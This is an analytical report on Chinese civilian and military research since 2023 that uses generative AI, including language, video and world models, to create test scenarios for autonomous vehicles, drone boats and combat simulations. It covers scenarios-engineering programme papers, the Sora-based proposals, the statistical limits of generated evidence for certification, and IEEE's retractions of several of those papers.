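# Generative AI for Creating Test Scenarios in Chinese Simulation-Based Testing since 2023

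## Scenario-based testing and what generative models add

Simulation-based testing evaluates a vehicle, ship, weapon or program by how it behaves in a simulation. Each test scenario describes a setting, the actors in it and how events unfold, precisely enough to run in a simulator or on a test range. People used to write scenarios by hand, extract them from recordings or sample them from formulas. Since 2023, Chinese civilian and military researchers have proposed using generative AI for much of this work, with language models writing the scenario, video models generating the surroundings, and related models producing hard cases. The civilian work deals mostly with automated cars and usually appears in full papers with experiments. Most of the military work is available to outsiders only as short papers, abstracts, patents and press reports, so it supports weaker conclusions.

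### Why a checklist falls short

Testers can check much ordinary equipment against a list. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of checking whether a lidar, a laser range sensor, returns more than three points from a one-metre-square object 200 metres away, and calls this function testing. Performance testing repeats the check over a range of inputs and conditions. Intelligence testing examines whether the vehicle perceives, plans and steers sensibly in broad, loosely defined situations, which no list can cover completely.

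Learned behaviour makes the difficulty worse because it comes from training data, and an engineer cannot tell from the code which inputs the system will treat alike. A boat that avoids a trawler at 400 metres may fail to detect it at 380 metres when the sun is behind the trawler. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert-specified scenarios, each with an ideal output, have not so far made intelligence testing efficient or reliable.

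Automated vehicles can be tested by driving them long distances on the road. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, accept this approach for driver assistance but call it uneconomic for higher levels of automation. Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* adds that road tests can endanger other drivers. Scenario-based testing instead varies the driving situations deliberately.

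### One encounter at three levels

Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of scenario. The example here, which uses invented numbers, is a drone boat that meets a fishing vessel in fog.

A functional scenario is a sentence such as "In thick fog, a drone boat on patrol meets a fishing vessel crossing from its right." Experts can read and debate it, and write others like it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter.

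| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 50 to 1,000 m | 200 m |
| Drone boat's speed | 10 to 30 knots | 20 knots |
| Fishing vessel's speed | 0 to 10 knots | 6 knots |
| Angle between the courses | 45 to 135 degrees | 90 degrees |
| Distance at the start | 500 to 3,000 m | 1,500 m |
| Gap between arrivals at the crossing point | 0 to 60 s | 0 s |

The ranges can carry probabilities and conditions, such as boats going slower as visibility drops. A simulator can run only the concrete scenario. The values in the table, unlike the sentence, are specific enough to calculate the warning time. The boats close at about 10.7 metres a second, so a camera with a range of 200 metres gives at most 19 seconds between first sight and collision.

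According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), concrete scenarios came first because simulators needed exact traffic situations, and logical scenarios followed as a way to sample many concrete ones. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a later proposal that adds an "abstract" level between the functional and logical levels, where scenarios are described in a formal language that a machine can read. Many language-model methods produce scenarios in languages of this kind.

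### From scenario to result

The test begins when the simulator loads the concrete scenario. A scenario is executable if its file loads and runs without error, and a badly written one fails at this step. The simulator then places the two boats, computes the waves and hull motion, and renders what the drone boat's camera and radar would pick up. Water is hard to simulate well. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) judged sea trials too slow and costly, and found that pure simulation did not reproduce the boat's motion realistically enough. Their paper, *Design of the Autonomous Navigation Test System for Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, describes a system that keeps the scene and sensors virtual, puts a real boat's drive and hull in the loop, and synchronises the real boat's position and attitude with those of its digital double.

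The system under test, here the navigation software, receives the simulated sensor data and issues rudder and throttle commands. Fog delays its detection of other vessels and hides how a dangerous encounter is developing, as *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) notes. In a closed-loop test the fishing vessel also reacts, perhaps by sounding a horn or turning away, while in an open-loop test it holds its course whatever the drone boat does.

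A test also needs an oracle, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether the system passed. A concrete scenario does not include one, and Menzel and colleagues point out that it becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour, including acceptable variations. A simple oracle for the boats might require them to stay at least 150 metres apart throughout. But a boat could keep that distance and still break the international collision regulations, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* lists translating those regulations into algorithms as a continuing difficulty.

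The test produces a log and a verdict. In this run, the software detected the vessel at 121 seconds, turned at 126 seconds, passed 40 metres away, and failed. An engineer can replay the run, change the software and try again. The verdict applies only to this concrete scenario. How far engineers can generalise from it to fog in general depends on coverage, the share of relevant situations that the whole set of tests includes.

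### The older ways of making scenarios

Experts can write scenarios from experience. These scenarios are readable and usually make sense, but writing them is slow, the level of detail varies between experts, and they omit dangers the experts have not thought of.

Recorded data supplies situations that really happened. However, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) observe in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from Munich, that real-world datasets often lack the rare, safety-critical cases testers most want. A harbour's tracking records, for example, may hold thousands of uneventful crossings and hardly any near misses in fog. The recorded vessels also cannot respond to a vessel added in simulation.

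Sampling draws concrete scenarios from a logical one. The obvious method is a grid, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of the six parameters in the table give a million runs, which would take one machine nearly two years at a minute a run. Adding a second fishing vessel with four parameters raises the total to ten billion. *Research progress on test scenario of ship autonomous navigation*, a Chinese review, lists this combinatorial explosion among the problems that must be solved for practical use. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), citing earlier work, reports that grids can also miss worst cases that fall between the sampled values.

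More efficient sampling methods make dangerous behaviour artificially common, then correct the statistics for it. *From Software-Defined Vehicles to Self-Driving Vehicles* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2018) summarises a University of Michigan study that modelled human drivers from 1.3 million miles of ordinary driving and cut test time by a factor of 300 to 100,000. The saving applied to lane changes and car-following, and the results depend on the accuracy of the driver model.

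Search-based testing uses an algorithm to look for scenarios in which a system fails. The algorithm runs a scenario, scores how close the system came to disaster, changes the parameters and runs it again. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies this to a ship's collision-avoidance software in a three-vessel encounter. It moves the waypoints on the other vessels' routes to find the scenarios in which the ship hits at least one of them. The software was known to handle threats one at a time rather than together, so the testers knew what sort of failure to expect. Search requires many simulator runs and can only vary parameters that someone defined beforehand, so it will not find failures caused by fog if fog is not a parameter.

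Chen and colleagues see an unsolved conflict between finding difficult scenarios quickly and covering as many situations as possible. Someone also still had to think of each encounter and turn its written description into parameters. In 2018, Menzel and colleagues called for tools to do both tasks, and generative models are candidates for these tasks.

### What the models produce

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Three kinds matter for testing.

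A language model generates text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next, and that text can be program code or a scenario file. Given the sentence about the fog, the model can propose parameters and ranges, pick values, and write the file that a simulator loads. It can also suggest encounters nobody asked for, such as a trawler with its nets out. Even when the output is fluent, the file may not run, or it may describe movements that the boats could not make.

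A diffusion model produces images, video or paths of movement. During training, developers add random noise to real examples step by step until only noise remains, and the model learns to undo each step. To generate a new example, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by text, a map or a layout of objects. For the drone boat, it could generate the camera's view of a hull emerging from fog. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey that vehicles in generated driving videos may defy inertia or pass in front of things that should hide them. Such errors are one part of the problem of fidelity, which is how closely a scenario matches reality in the respects that matter to the test.

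A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. In the usual design, an encoder compresses the current view into a short list of numbers, z. A predictor combines z with a memory of what came before and an action such as "rudder left", and outputs the next z, which the model can turn back into a picture. By repeatedly taking its own predictions as input, the model generates a whole sequence that never happened. Unlike an ordinary video generator, it responds to actions, so if the drone boat turns, the picture turns with it. This makes a closed-loop test possible.

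Testers can adapt these models in several ways. With prompting, the tester changes only the input, by adding background, a few worked examples or a request to reason in steps. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on specialised examples, though it need not change much of it. According to the same survey, one method for fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, trains only about 37.7 million parameters and gets comparable results.

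Retrieval leaves the model as it is and connects it to a document store. When a request arrives, a search component finds relevant passages, such as the collision regulations or a working scenario file for a similar encounter, and adds them to the prompt so the model can copy from them. Retrieval suits organisations whose documents are secret or change often, but if the search returns the wrong passage, the model may still use it.

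### Parallel testing

In parallel testing, a real system and a virtual counterpart run together, and testers use each to improve the other. The idea comes from Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose wider method is to build an artificial version of a complex system, experiment on it by computer, then run it alongside the real one with feedback in both directions. In *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a real and a virtual test ground that evolve together in repeated cycles. They rank this approach above the digital twin, which in their account only describes its original, whereas a parallel system also predicts and prescribes. One of them works in Wang's laboratory, so the ranking is not fully independent.

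Han and colleagues report that organisers tried parallel methods at a national contest for intelligent vehicles as early as 2016, and Li, Wang and colleagues set out a full framework in *Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction* in 2019. A newer platform, *VP-AutoTest* (2025), illustrates the approach. During a left turn at a T-junction, the safety operator took over and braked to let an oncoming car pass. The platform continued the scenario in simulation with the driving algorithm still in charge, and the algorithm completed the turn safely with less braking. However, the simulated oncoming driver slowed down to yield, so the algorithm's good result depends on a guess about how another driver would behave.

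Parallel testing needs a constant supply of artificial scenes, and its users already accepted invented situations as evidence about real machines. Chen and colleagues note that by 2023 researchers were using deep learning to turn everyday driving images into rare ones. We can reasonably infer that this made generative models easy to adopt. The overlap in people is better established. Wang also leads, with Xuan Li, scenarios engineering, the agenda that makes designed scenarios the basis for training and certifying AI.

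### Where civilian and military work meet

Published affiliations show some of the overlap in people. Han and colleagues list Wang both at the Academy and at the National University of Defense Technology's Research Center for Military Computational Experiments and Parallel Systems Technology, whose name includes two of the three parts of his method. *Advances and frontiers of key technologies in intelligent navigation* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of uncrewed naval craft, has authors from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a warship design centre and a numbered unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Foundation models and intelligent decision-making* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has authors from the defence university and the Dalian Naval Academy, as well as from Tsinghua and several institutes of the Academy.

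Military and civilian methods also overlap. In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024), of the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, recommend the civilian techniques of fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval. They describe Tianji, a Chinese defence product, as an application built around the civilian models ChatGLM, LLaMA and BLOOM. They also explain that the military cannot simply start from scratch because its texts are secret, inconsistent in format, scattered over separate networks and expensive to label. However, their review is about command and planning rather than testing.

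The boat test system built by Liu and colleagues, who work at a state shipbuilding institute and Beihang University, closely resembles Tsinghua University's car test system. It connects real machinery to a virtual scene, much as Tsinghua connected a real car and track to simulated traffic. Shared authorship on papers shows contact between institutions, but neither that contact nor the resemblance establishes that they shared any particular tool. It is therefore a plausible inference, not an established fact, that military tests now use scenario generators built for cars.

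### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 prompted the interest in both fields. The first military entries below concern command work. The record of military testing prototypes is separate and less complete.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The *PLA Daily* prints an article on military uses of large models, which the police university's Gao and colleagues later cite |
| May 2023 | The Munich survey by Gao and colleagues begins its monthly count of papers on foundation models and driving scenarios |
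| August 2023 | "Aiwu", a command assistant from the police university, wins both tracks of a defence contest for large models |
| November 2023 | Liu and colleagues publish their part-real, part-virtual test system for uncrewed boats |
| October 2024 | The police university's review of military foundation models appears |
| May 2025 | The Munich survey's count closes, with 93 works on scenario generation; Huang and colleagues publish their joint civilian and military review |
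| December 2025 | *VP-AutoTest* combines a real car with a simulation that continues after a human takes over |
| November 2026 | *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* shows the older search method still in use for ships |

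## Programme papers on scenarios engineering and the retractions among them

Fei-Yue Wang, Xuan Li and their co-authors argue for scenarios engineering mostly in programme papers, short articles that propose a research direction and describe what it might achieve. Their examples mostly involve cars, though Wang has also had ties to military command research. A curriculum vitae from Macau University of Science and Technology, *Fei-Yue Wang*, lists Wang as founding editor-in-chief of China's *Journal of Command and Control* from 2015 to 2021.

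### From features to scenarios

The programme's founding statement is *From Features Engineering to Scenarios Engineering for Trustworthy AI*, which Li and colleagues published in 2022 in a magazine of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Features engineering tries to improve a learning system by improving its features, the measurable properties it uses to make decisions, such as the outline of a hull. Li and colleagues argue that this can produce accurate systems that nobody can interpret or rely on. For example, a drone boat's detector might score well on harbour photographs while its developers have no idea what it will do when fog hides the waterline. In scenarios engineering, developers instead design situations, train the system in them and judge it by how it behaves there.

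The article organises this work into three pairs of terms, which are easiest to follow in their ordinary engineering senses.

- **Intelligence and index.** Intelligence is the ability that developers want, such as avoiding other vessels in fog. An index measures it, for example as the share of encounters in which the boat stays at least 150 metres clear.
- **Calibration and certification.** Calibration adjusts a system against a reference, for instance until the distances its camera estimates match measured ones. Certification is a formal statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that the system meets a standard for particular uses.
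- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks a system against its written specification. Validation asks whether a system that meets the specification does what its users need.

The fog encounter in the previous section shows the difference between verification and validation. The software detected the fishing vessel at 121 seconds and turned at 126, so it passes verification if the specification required a turn within five seconds of detection. It fails validation because the vessel it was steering passed 40 metres from the other one.

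The programme's own papers use the terms more loosely. In a 2023 paper on foundation models, an index is a measure or goal for a model, while in a 2024 paper on driving data, indexing means cataloguing recorded scenarios. Certification applies to each vehicle in one paper and to extreme scenarios in another. Researchers can label a scenario as extreme by themselves, but certifying a vehicle requires an agreed standard and an authority willing to apply it, so results about scenario labels provide little evidence on whether a car should be certified.

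### The six-layer architecture

Li, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to foundation models in *A Novel Scenarios Engineering Methodology for Foundation Models in Metaverse*. They worried that, because these models are black boxes, an attacker could poison the training data with misinformation or deliberate bias and the damage would be hard to see. They were also concerned that the rising demands of deploying such models shut ordinary researchers out of the work. They proposed building and examining the models inside a "metaverse", here a virtual environment connected to real equipment and people, which they divided into six layers.

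The table applies the six names to the drone boat. The roles are illustrative, based on what such names usually mean in system design, and are not the paper's definitions.

| Layer | Likely role in testing a drone boat |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Computers, networks, sensors and the boat itself |
| Operation | Running simulations and passing data between the real boat and its virtual copy |
| Knowledge | Charts, collision regulations and past encounters, in a form programs can use |
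| Intelligence | The foundation models and the navigation software |
| Management | Control over model versions, data and required tests |
| Interaction | The screens and commands through which people give instructions and inspect results |

According to the abstract, the layers together create closed-loop environments that are part virtual and part real, and shared by people and machines. These environments supply measures and goals for the foundation model, which Li and colleagues say lets them "fully validate and calibrate" it. The abstract supports this with a list of use cases from the car industry, meant to show possible benefits. It mentions no experiment or comparison with a model developed without the six layers. The architecture usefully lists what a test organisation would need, but it does not determine how many scenarios are enough or what score a model must reach.

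A letter from the same year, *Advanced Scenario Generation for Calibration and Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), is closer to practice. It reports on a workshop about combining scenarios engineering with existing simulators and road tests. The participants favoured making simulated scenes more realistic in content and appearance. They also favoured mixing virtual and physical elements, much as parallel testing does, to make road tests safer and more varied.

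### The programme applied to recorded traffic

The clearest technical work under the programme's name is *VistaScenario* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which uses recorded driving and does not generate scenarios. It was written by researchers at Tsinghua University, the autonomous-driving arm of the ride-hailing company DiDi, and Wang's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper addresses a practical difficulty with traffic recordings. They are continuous streams, so a tester who wants dangerous merges has to find where each one begins and ends.

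Chang and colleagues first sort encounters by how the vehicles' paths conflict. Three types can happen anywhere on the road: one car follows another, two cars meet head-on, or one car takes another's right of way, usually by changing lanes. The other two happen at fixed places, when cars merge into one lane or cross paths at a junction. They treat every complex encounter as a combination of these five types.

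A program then goes through the recording from the point of view of one car. It looks for vehicles in the same area, checks whether their paths conflict with the car's now or will soon, marks when each interaction starts and ends, and assigns it a type. It joins consecutive frames of the same type into one segment and discards vehicles that do not interact with the car.

The last step compares segments within a type, for example by how risky they are. Two merges rarely last equally long, so the program cannot simply compare them frame by frame. Chang and colleagues adapt dynamic time warping, an established method that stretches one sequence to fit another. If *d(i, j)* is the difference between frame *i* of the first segment and frame *j* of the second, the smallest total difference up to that point is

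*D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]*.

Suppose one merge has risk scores of 1, 3, 1 and another has 1, 1, 3, 1. The method matches the first frame of the shorter merge to the first two frames of the longer one and finds a distance of zero, because the longer merge is the same event with a slower start. In *VistaScenario* each frame is a graph of vehicles, lanes and the relations between them, so the method can also compare scenes with different numbers of vehicles.

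Chang and colleagues applied this to two public datasets of real driving and used the extracted segments to test a model that predicts where vehicles will go. The test is evidence that scenarios engineering can organise data and find hard cases, but it covered only one component of a driving system, and all the cases came from real driving. Chang and colleagues see promise in foundation models, including Sora, for recognising driving behaviour, but warn that the outputs are "sometimes uncertain and unreasonable" and that the models are expensive to train and use.

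### What the Sora papers added

In February 2024 the American company OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into video. OpenAI said it could produce clips up to a minute long, and presented it as a step towards teaching AI to understand and simulate the physical world in motion. Engineering journal issues dated February to April 2024 carried at least seven papers with Sora in the title, several by Wang and close collaborators.

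*When Does Sora Show* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2024) linked Sora to "imaginative intelligence". Wang had written about the game-playing program AlphaGo in 2016, and a 2023 article on ChatGPT described a move from algorithmic to linguistic intelligence. Imaginative intelligence is the next stage in this series, in which a machine produces scenes that nobody has recorded. In testing, an engineer could then describe a danger and receive a video of it.

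Li, Miao and colleagues (2024) applied this most directly to testing in *Sora for Senarios Engineering of Intelligent Vehicles* (the misspelling is in the published title), which IEEE has since retracted. The letter presents Sora as a way to reduce physical filming and produce more extreme scenarios, so that developers can train and test vehicles more comprehensively.

Related papers propose other uses for Sora. *Sora-based Parallel Vision for Smart Sensing of Intelligent Vehicles* describes three stages of machine perception, from basic to generalised, that Sora might help vehicles progress through. *Sora for Hierarchical Parallel Motion Planner* (2024) proposes including emergencies outside a vehicle's normal experience in its decision-making. Both papers are four pages long and mainly suggest directions for later research.

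Probably few of these authors had used Sora themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, noted at the time that few people outside OpenAI had tried it. In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, he called the published videos "cherry-picked". OpenAI opened Sora to the public only in December 2024 and, according to its *Sora is here*, only in places where ChatGPT was available, which did not include mainland China. The early papers are therefore best read as forecasts based largely on OpenAI's demonstrations.

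#### Artificiofactual experiments

The Sora papers also promoted the "artificiofactual experiment", which is run in a generated world. The title of another article Wang co-wrote, on computational social systems, presents it as a step beyond the counterfactual experiment.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if one thing had been different, for example whether the drone boat would have cleared the fishing vessel by 150 metres if it had turned at 121 seconds instead of 126. The standard method starts by working out the conditions of that encounter from the record, such as the current, the visibility and how the fishing vessel's skipper behaved. The analyst then changes only the time of the turn and calculates the outcome under the same conditions. The answer depends on a causal model of what changing the time of the turn would affect.

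In an artificiofactual experiment, researchers generate a world in which the boat turns at 121 seconds and observe what happens. The outcome is a fact about that artificial world. The approach saves a lot of work. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Sora for Intelligent Vehicles*, point out that planning agents and customising scenarios for complex systems is laborious, and they suggest that Sora-type models could help by showing the situation as video. According to the abstract, which refers to "prospective effects", the paper also discusses how far away this still is.

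Keeping everything else the same is difficult. If an engineer changes "turns late" to "turns early" in a prompt, a video model may also change the swell, the fog or the course of the fishing vessel, so comparing the two clips would not isolate the effect of the turn. Conventional simulators avoid this by fixing every other parameter and reusing the same random numbers. Using a generated world to answer the counterfactual question requires similar control, and imposing that control again requires a view about which changes cause which.

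### Testing the argument

Put together, the papers suggest an argument for using video models in certification. None of them sets it out in this form, but it has four premises:

1. Certifying an intelligent vehicle requires very many scenarios.
2. Real scenarios of the important kinds are scarce.
3. Video models can supply them.
4. Scenarios supplied in this way count as evidence about the vehicle.

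#### Certification requires very many scenarios

Li and colleagues say in the Sora letter that scenarios engineering relies on "an unprecedented volume of scenarios". Simple statistics support this. If a vehicle fails in a proportion *p* of real encounters, and testers draw *n* encounters independently from real traffic, the chance that it passes all of them is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be 0.05 or less, which takes roughly *3/p* encounters without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

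The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and come from real traffic. Ten thousand clips of nearly the same foggy crossing are equivalent to far fewer than ten thousand independent encounters. A distance measure such as the one in *VistaScenario* could help by showing how much each new scenario differs from those already in the set. Certification also requires someone to define acceptable behaviour and decide which conditions the certificate covers, however many scenarios are available.

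#### Real scenarios are scarce

Data on ordinary traffic is plentiful, but the Munich survey described in the previous section confirms that public datasets often lack the rare, dangerous events that matter most to safety. Staging such events is expensive, and some are too dangerous to stage.

The shortage exists partly because some rare cases in existing recordings are unlabelled. Chang and colleagues extracted extreme interactions from such recordings. Older methods can also produce rare events by searching or sampling a simulator's parameters. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to create scenarios artificially, but not a reason to use a video model in particular.

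#### Video models can supply them

A clip of a hull emerging from fog could help test whether a camera system detects hulls. Testing the navigation software requires the positions and speeds of the vessels, often radar or lidar readings as well, and a scene that changes when the boat turns. A fixed clip allows only an open-loop test. Even for the camera, someone has to mark where the hull is in every frame before an oracle can score the detector, whereas a conventional simulator already has that information.

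Errors in the clip are a further problem, which the proponents recognised. Li and colleagues analysed Sora's limits in modelling physics and cause and effect, and accepted that these "may affect its effectiveness" in scenarios engineering. These limits are serious for collision tests, which are mostly about physics and cause and effect. If a generated vessel stops instantly, the software may pass an encounter that would have ended in a collision at sea.

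Jianqiu Zhang is harsher in *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model* (2024), which examines clips in which new objects appear at random and a plastic chair changes shape. Zhang concludes that Sora works mainly in a "dreaming mode", composing convincing objects without the constraints that govern how real objects move and change. In Zhang's view, more training would not fix this because the fault is in the architecture.

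The philosopher Wu Jing of Nanjing Normal University, 吴 (2024), raises related doubts in *从"世界模拟器"可以走向通用人工智能吗?* ("Can the 'World Simulator' Evolve into General Artificial Intelligence?"). Wu argues that generative AI based on deep learning processes relations between units of information without truly understanding how the world works. Wu also finds current models weak at counterfactual reasoning. If Wu is right, artificiofactual experiments have the same weakness they were supposed to avoid, because the generator must still predict the consequences of a change correctly.

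In *作为后电影的Sora影像* ("Sora as Post Cinema"), Jiang Yuhui of East China Normal University (姜, 2024) sees a tension between Sora as an artistic tool and as a scientific model of the world. This tension also affects testers, who need the wave that a hull of a given weight would make at a given speed, while a film-maker can accept any wave that looks right.

An engineer could reply that a testing tool doesn't need to understand what it simulates. Engineers trust wind tunnels because they have compared the results with flight and know where the two differ. This seems right, and it weakens the purely philosophical objection. But it means the tool's results must be checked by measurement, and the early Sora papers contain no comparable record of checks against real encounters. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* later tested Sora and other models on physical principles, including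 fluid dynamics and solid mechanics.

Zhang's claim that more training cannot help is also a prediction about a changing technology. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called Sora's successor "more physically accurate" than earlier systems. OpenAI likened the original Sora to GPT-1, the first and very limited model in its GPT series. This supports the view that the 2024 papers based their case on an immature tool, but it doesn't show how good such tools can become.

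#### Generated scenarios count as evidence

Passing tests on a video model's clips would not show that a vehicle is safe, even if the clips were flawless. When a vehicle fails in a generated scene, engineers can try to reproduce the failure in a trusted simulator or on a test range. If an impossible wave caused the failure, they have lost some time. A pass gives them nothing similar to follow up, and its value depends on how well the generated scenes represent those the vehicle will meet.

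The statistics make this precise. The correction that efficient sampling methods rely on, mentioned in the previous section, gives each result a weight:

*estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)*

*N* is the number of scenarios, and *f(x)* is 1 if the system fails scenario *x* and 0 otherwise. *p(x)* is how likely the scenario is in reality, and *q(x)* is how likely the generator is to produce it. Suppose the drone boat fails 40 of 1,000 generated fog encounters, and the generator makes each encounter 500 times as common as it is in the harbour. The estimated failure rate is 4 per cent divided by 500, or 8 in 100,000. If the true factor is 50, the estimate should be 80 in 100,000.

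A tester who samples from a defined logical scenario can calculate *q(x)* and may be able to estimate *p(x)* from traffic records. Sora returned a clip with neither figure. Engineers could have used its output to discover failures, but not, on its own, to estimate how often a vehicle would fail. Better-looking video would not fix this problem, which is the weakest point in the case for certification.

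### What became of Sora

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. In CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, a spokesperson says the research team will continue to work on world simulation, now to advance robotics. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the web and app versions closed on 26 April, with the API set to close on 24 September.

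Cost was a large part of the reason OpenAI stopped working on video generation. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team had proposed training a new model, and that the company cancelled the work altogether when faced with the expense. By then Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on one public leaderboard of text-to-video models, well behind models from the Chinese developers ByteDance and Kling, among others.

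Sora may still return as a film tool. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* first reported this in October 2026, and the details here come from 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the story. OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up whose founders include Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The start-up would adapt the model for film-makers, and OpenAI would receive shares. They had not agreed whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

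The closure does little to weaken the general argument, since Li and colleagues wrote about "Sora-like" technology and Chinese developers now offer stronger models. But it does show a practical weakness in evidence from a hosted service. A certifier re-examining a test two years later may need to generate the scene again with one detail changed, which can't be done if the company has switched the model off and only the saved clips remain.

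### The retractions

IEEE retracted the Sora letter because the journal had accepted it without the independent peer review that IEEE requires. According to the retraction notice, an expert committee examined how the journal had reviewed the letter and concluded that the process broke IEEE's publishing rules. IEEE removed the letter's content from Xplore, its online library. The authors disagreed with the retraction. The notice replaces a temporary expression of concern of 19 November 2024, which had alerted readers to an investigation. Library catalogues list the notice under the letter's own authors, as Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Retraction Notice*.

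The letter appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles*, and IEEE retracted at least four other articles from that journal with Wang as a co-author, for the same stated reason:

- an article on language models and the metaverse in autonomous racing, whose notice catalogues list under Li, Xu and colleagues (2026); the authors disagreed
- Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), on small aircraft for urban and regional transport; the authors disagreed
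- an article on "social radars" for vehicles, whose notice appears under Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026); the authors did not respond when IEEE contacted them
- an article on a "secured vehicle brain", whose notice appears under Fan, Zeng and colleagues

The notices for the first three of these also replace expressions of concern dated 19 November 2024.

Wang was the journal's editor-in-chief when it published the Sora letter. Wang's curriculum vitae dates the post from 2022, and the website of IEEE ITSS, the IEEE society for intelligent transport systems, lists Wang as editor-in-chief. The notices do not identify who handled the papers, explain how they were accepted, or attribute fault to any individual. Wang's editorship is relevant, but it does not show what went wrong.

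The status of the other papers in this section varies.

| Paper | Journal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *When Does Sora Show* | *IEEE/CAA Journal of Automatica Sinica* | No retraction mark in June 2026 |
| *A Novel Scenarios Engineering Methodology* | *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics: Systems* | Not named in any of the five notices |
| *VistaScenario* | Open preprint | Not named in any of the five notices |
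| *Sora for Intelligent Vehicles* | *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* | No mark in November 2025; later status unconfirmed |
| *Advanced Scenario Generation* | *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* | No mark in June 2025; later status unconfirmed |
| *Sora-based Parallel Vision* | *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* | Unconfirmed |
| *Sora for Hierarchical Parallel Motion Planner* | *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* | Unconfirmed |

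A catalogue record with no retraction mark is weak evidence that a paper has not been retracted. The Beijing Institute of Technology's catalogue, for example, does not mark its entry for the Sora letter as retracted, and lists the retraction notice separately.

Independent review gives readers some assurance that people with no stake in a paper have looked for its mistakes. Its absence removes that assurance but does not show whether the paper is right. The notices report no invented data or errors in reasoning. The Sora letter's claim that dangerous scenarios are scarce has good support elsewhere, while the hopes it expresses for video models were untested before the retraction and remained untested afterward. The retraction does change how other authors can use the letter. *When Does Sora Show* lists it among its references, and that reference now leads to an argument that the journal accepted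 without the independent review IEEE requires.

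## Military prototypes that write combat simulation scenarios

Chinese army researchers have mostly used language models to convert existing combat simulation scenarios (想定), written as documents for officers, into files that a simulator can run. This task is more clerical than the one anticipated in the Sora papers, in which future models would invent situations nobody had recorded.

Such a scenario sets out the forces on each side, their equipment, the terrain, the missions and the timing of events. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NER-based military simulation scenario development process*, distinguish the operational scenario, which is the text people read, from the executable scenario, which is the version the simulator loads. Take an invented sentence from an operational scenario:

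> At 06:00 a Red reconnaissance platoon leaves Village A with three vehicles, drives to Hill 12 and watches the bridge until 08:00.

An officer can easily follow this sentence, but before a simulator can run it, someone has to look up the coordinates of Hill 12, pick a vehicle from the simulator's database, choose a route and speed, and decide what the platoon does if it meets anyone. A long scenario may contain hundreds of such sentences.

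### What counts as a good scenario

A scenario file must be executable, agree with the source text, and be militarily plausible. A file that sends the platoon to Hill 21 instead of Hill 12 may load and run, but it does not agree with the source. If the file gets every detail of the sentence right but Hill 12 has no view of the bridge, the scenario is still implausible, because no competent officer would post a lookout there.

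A plausible scenario can still be worthless as a test. For example, if a sensor meant to spot vehicles under trees is tested on a platoon driving across open fields in clear weather, it will probably pass and its developers will learn very little.

Each of these qualities has to be checked differently. The simulator automatically checks whether a scenario is executable. Checking whether it agrees with the source takes a careful reader or an answer key, and checking whether it is plausible takes people with military experience. To judge a scenario's value as a test, engineers have to see whether it exposes faults that matter, for example by running it on software with known defects.

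### The labour that language models are meant to save

*A Review of Intelligent Generation of Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for using language models to write these scenarios. Only the abstract is readily available to outsiders. According to the abstract, the review analyses the shortcomings of the mainstream methods, discusses how language models could address them, and outlines "application paradigms", supporting technologies and research prospects. The stated purpose is to make combat simulation more efficient, but the abstract does not list the shortcomings or the paradigms.

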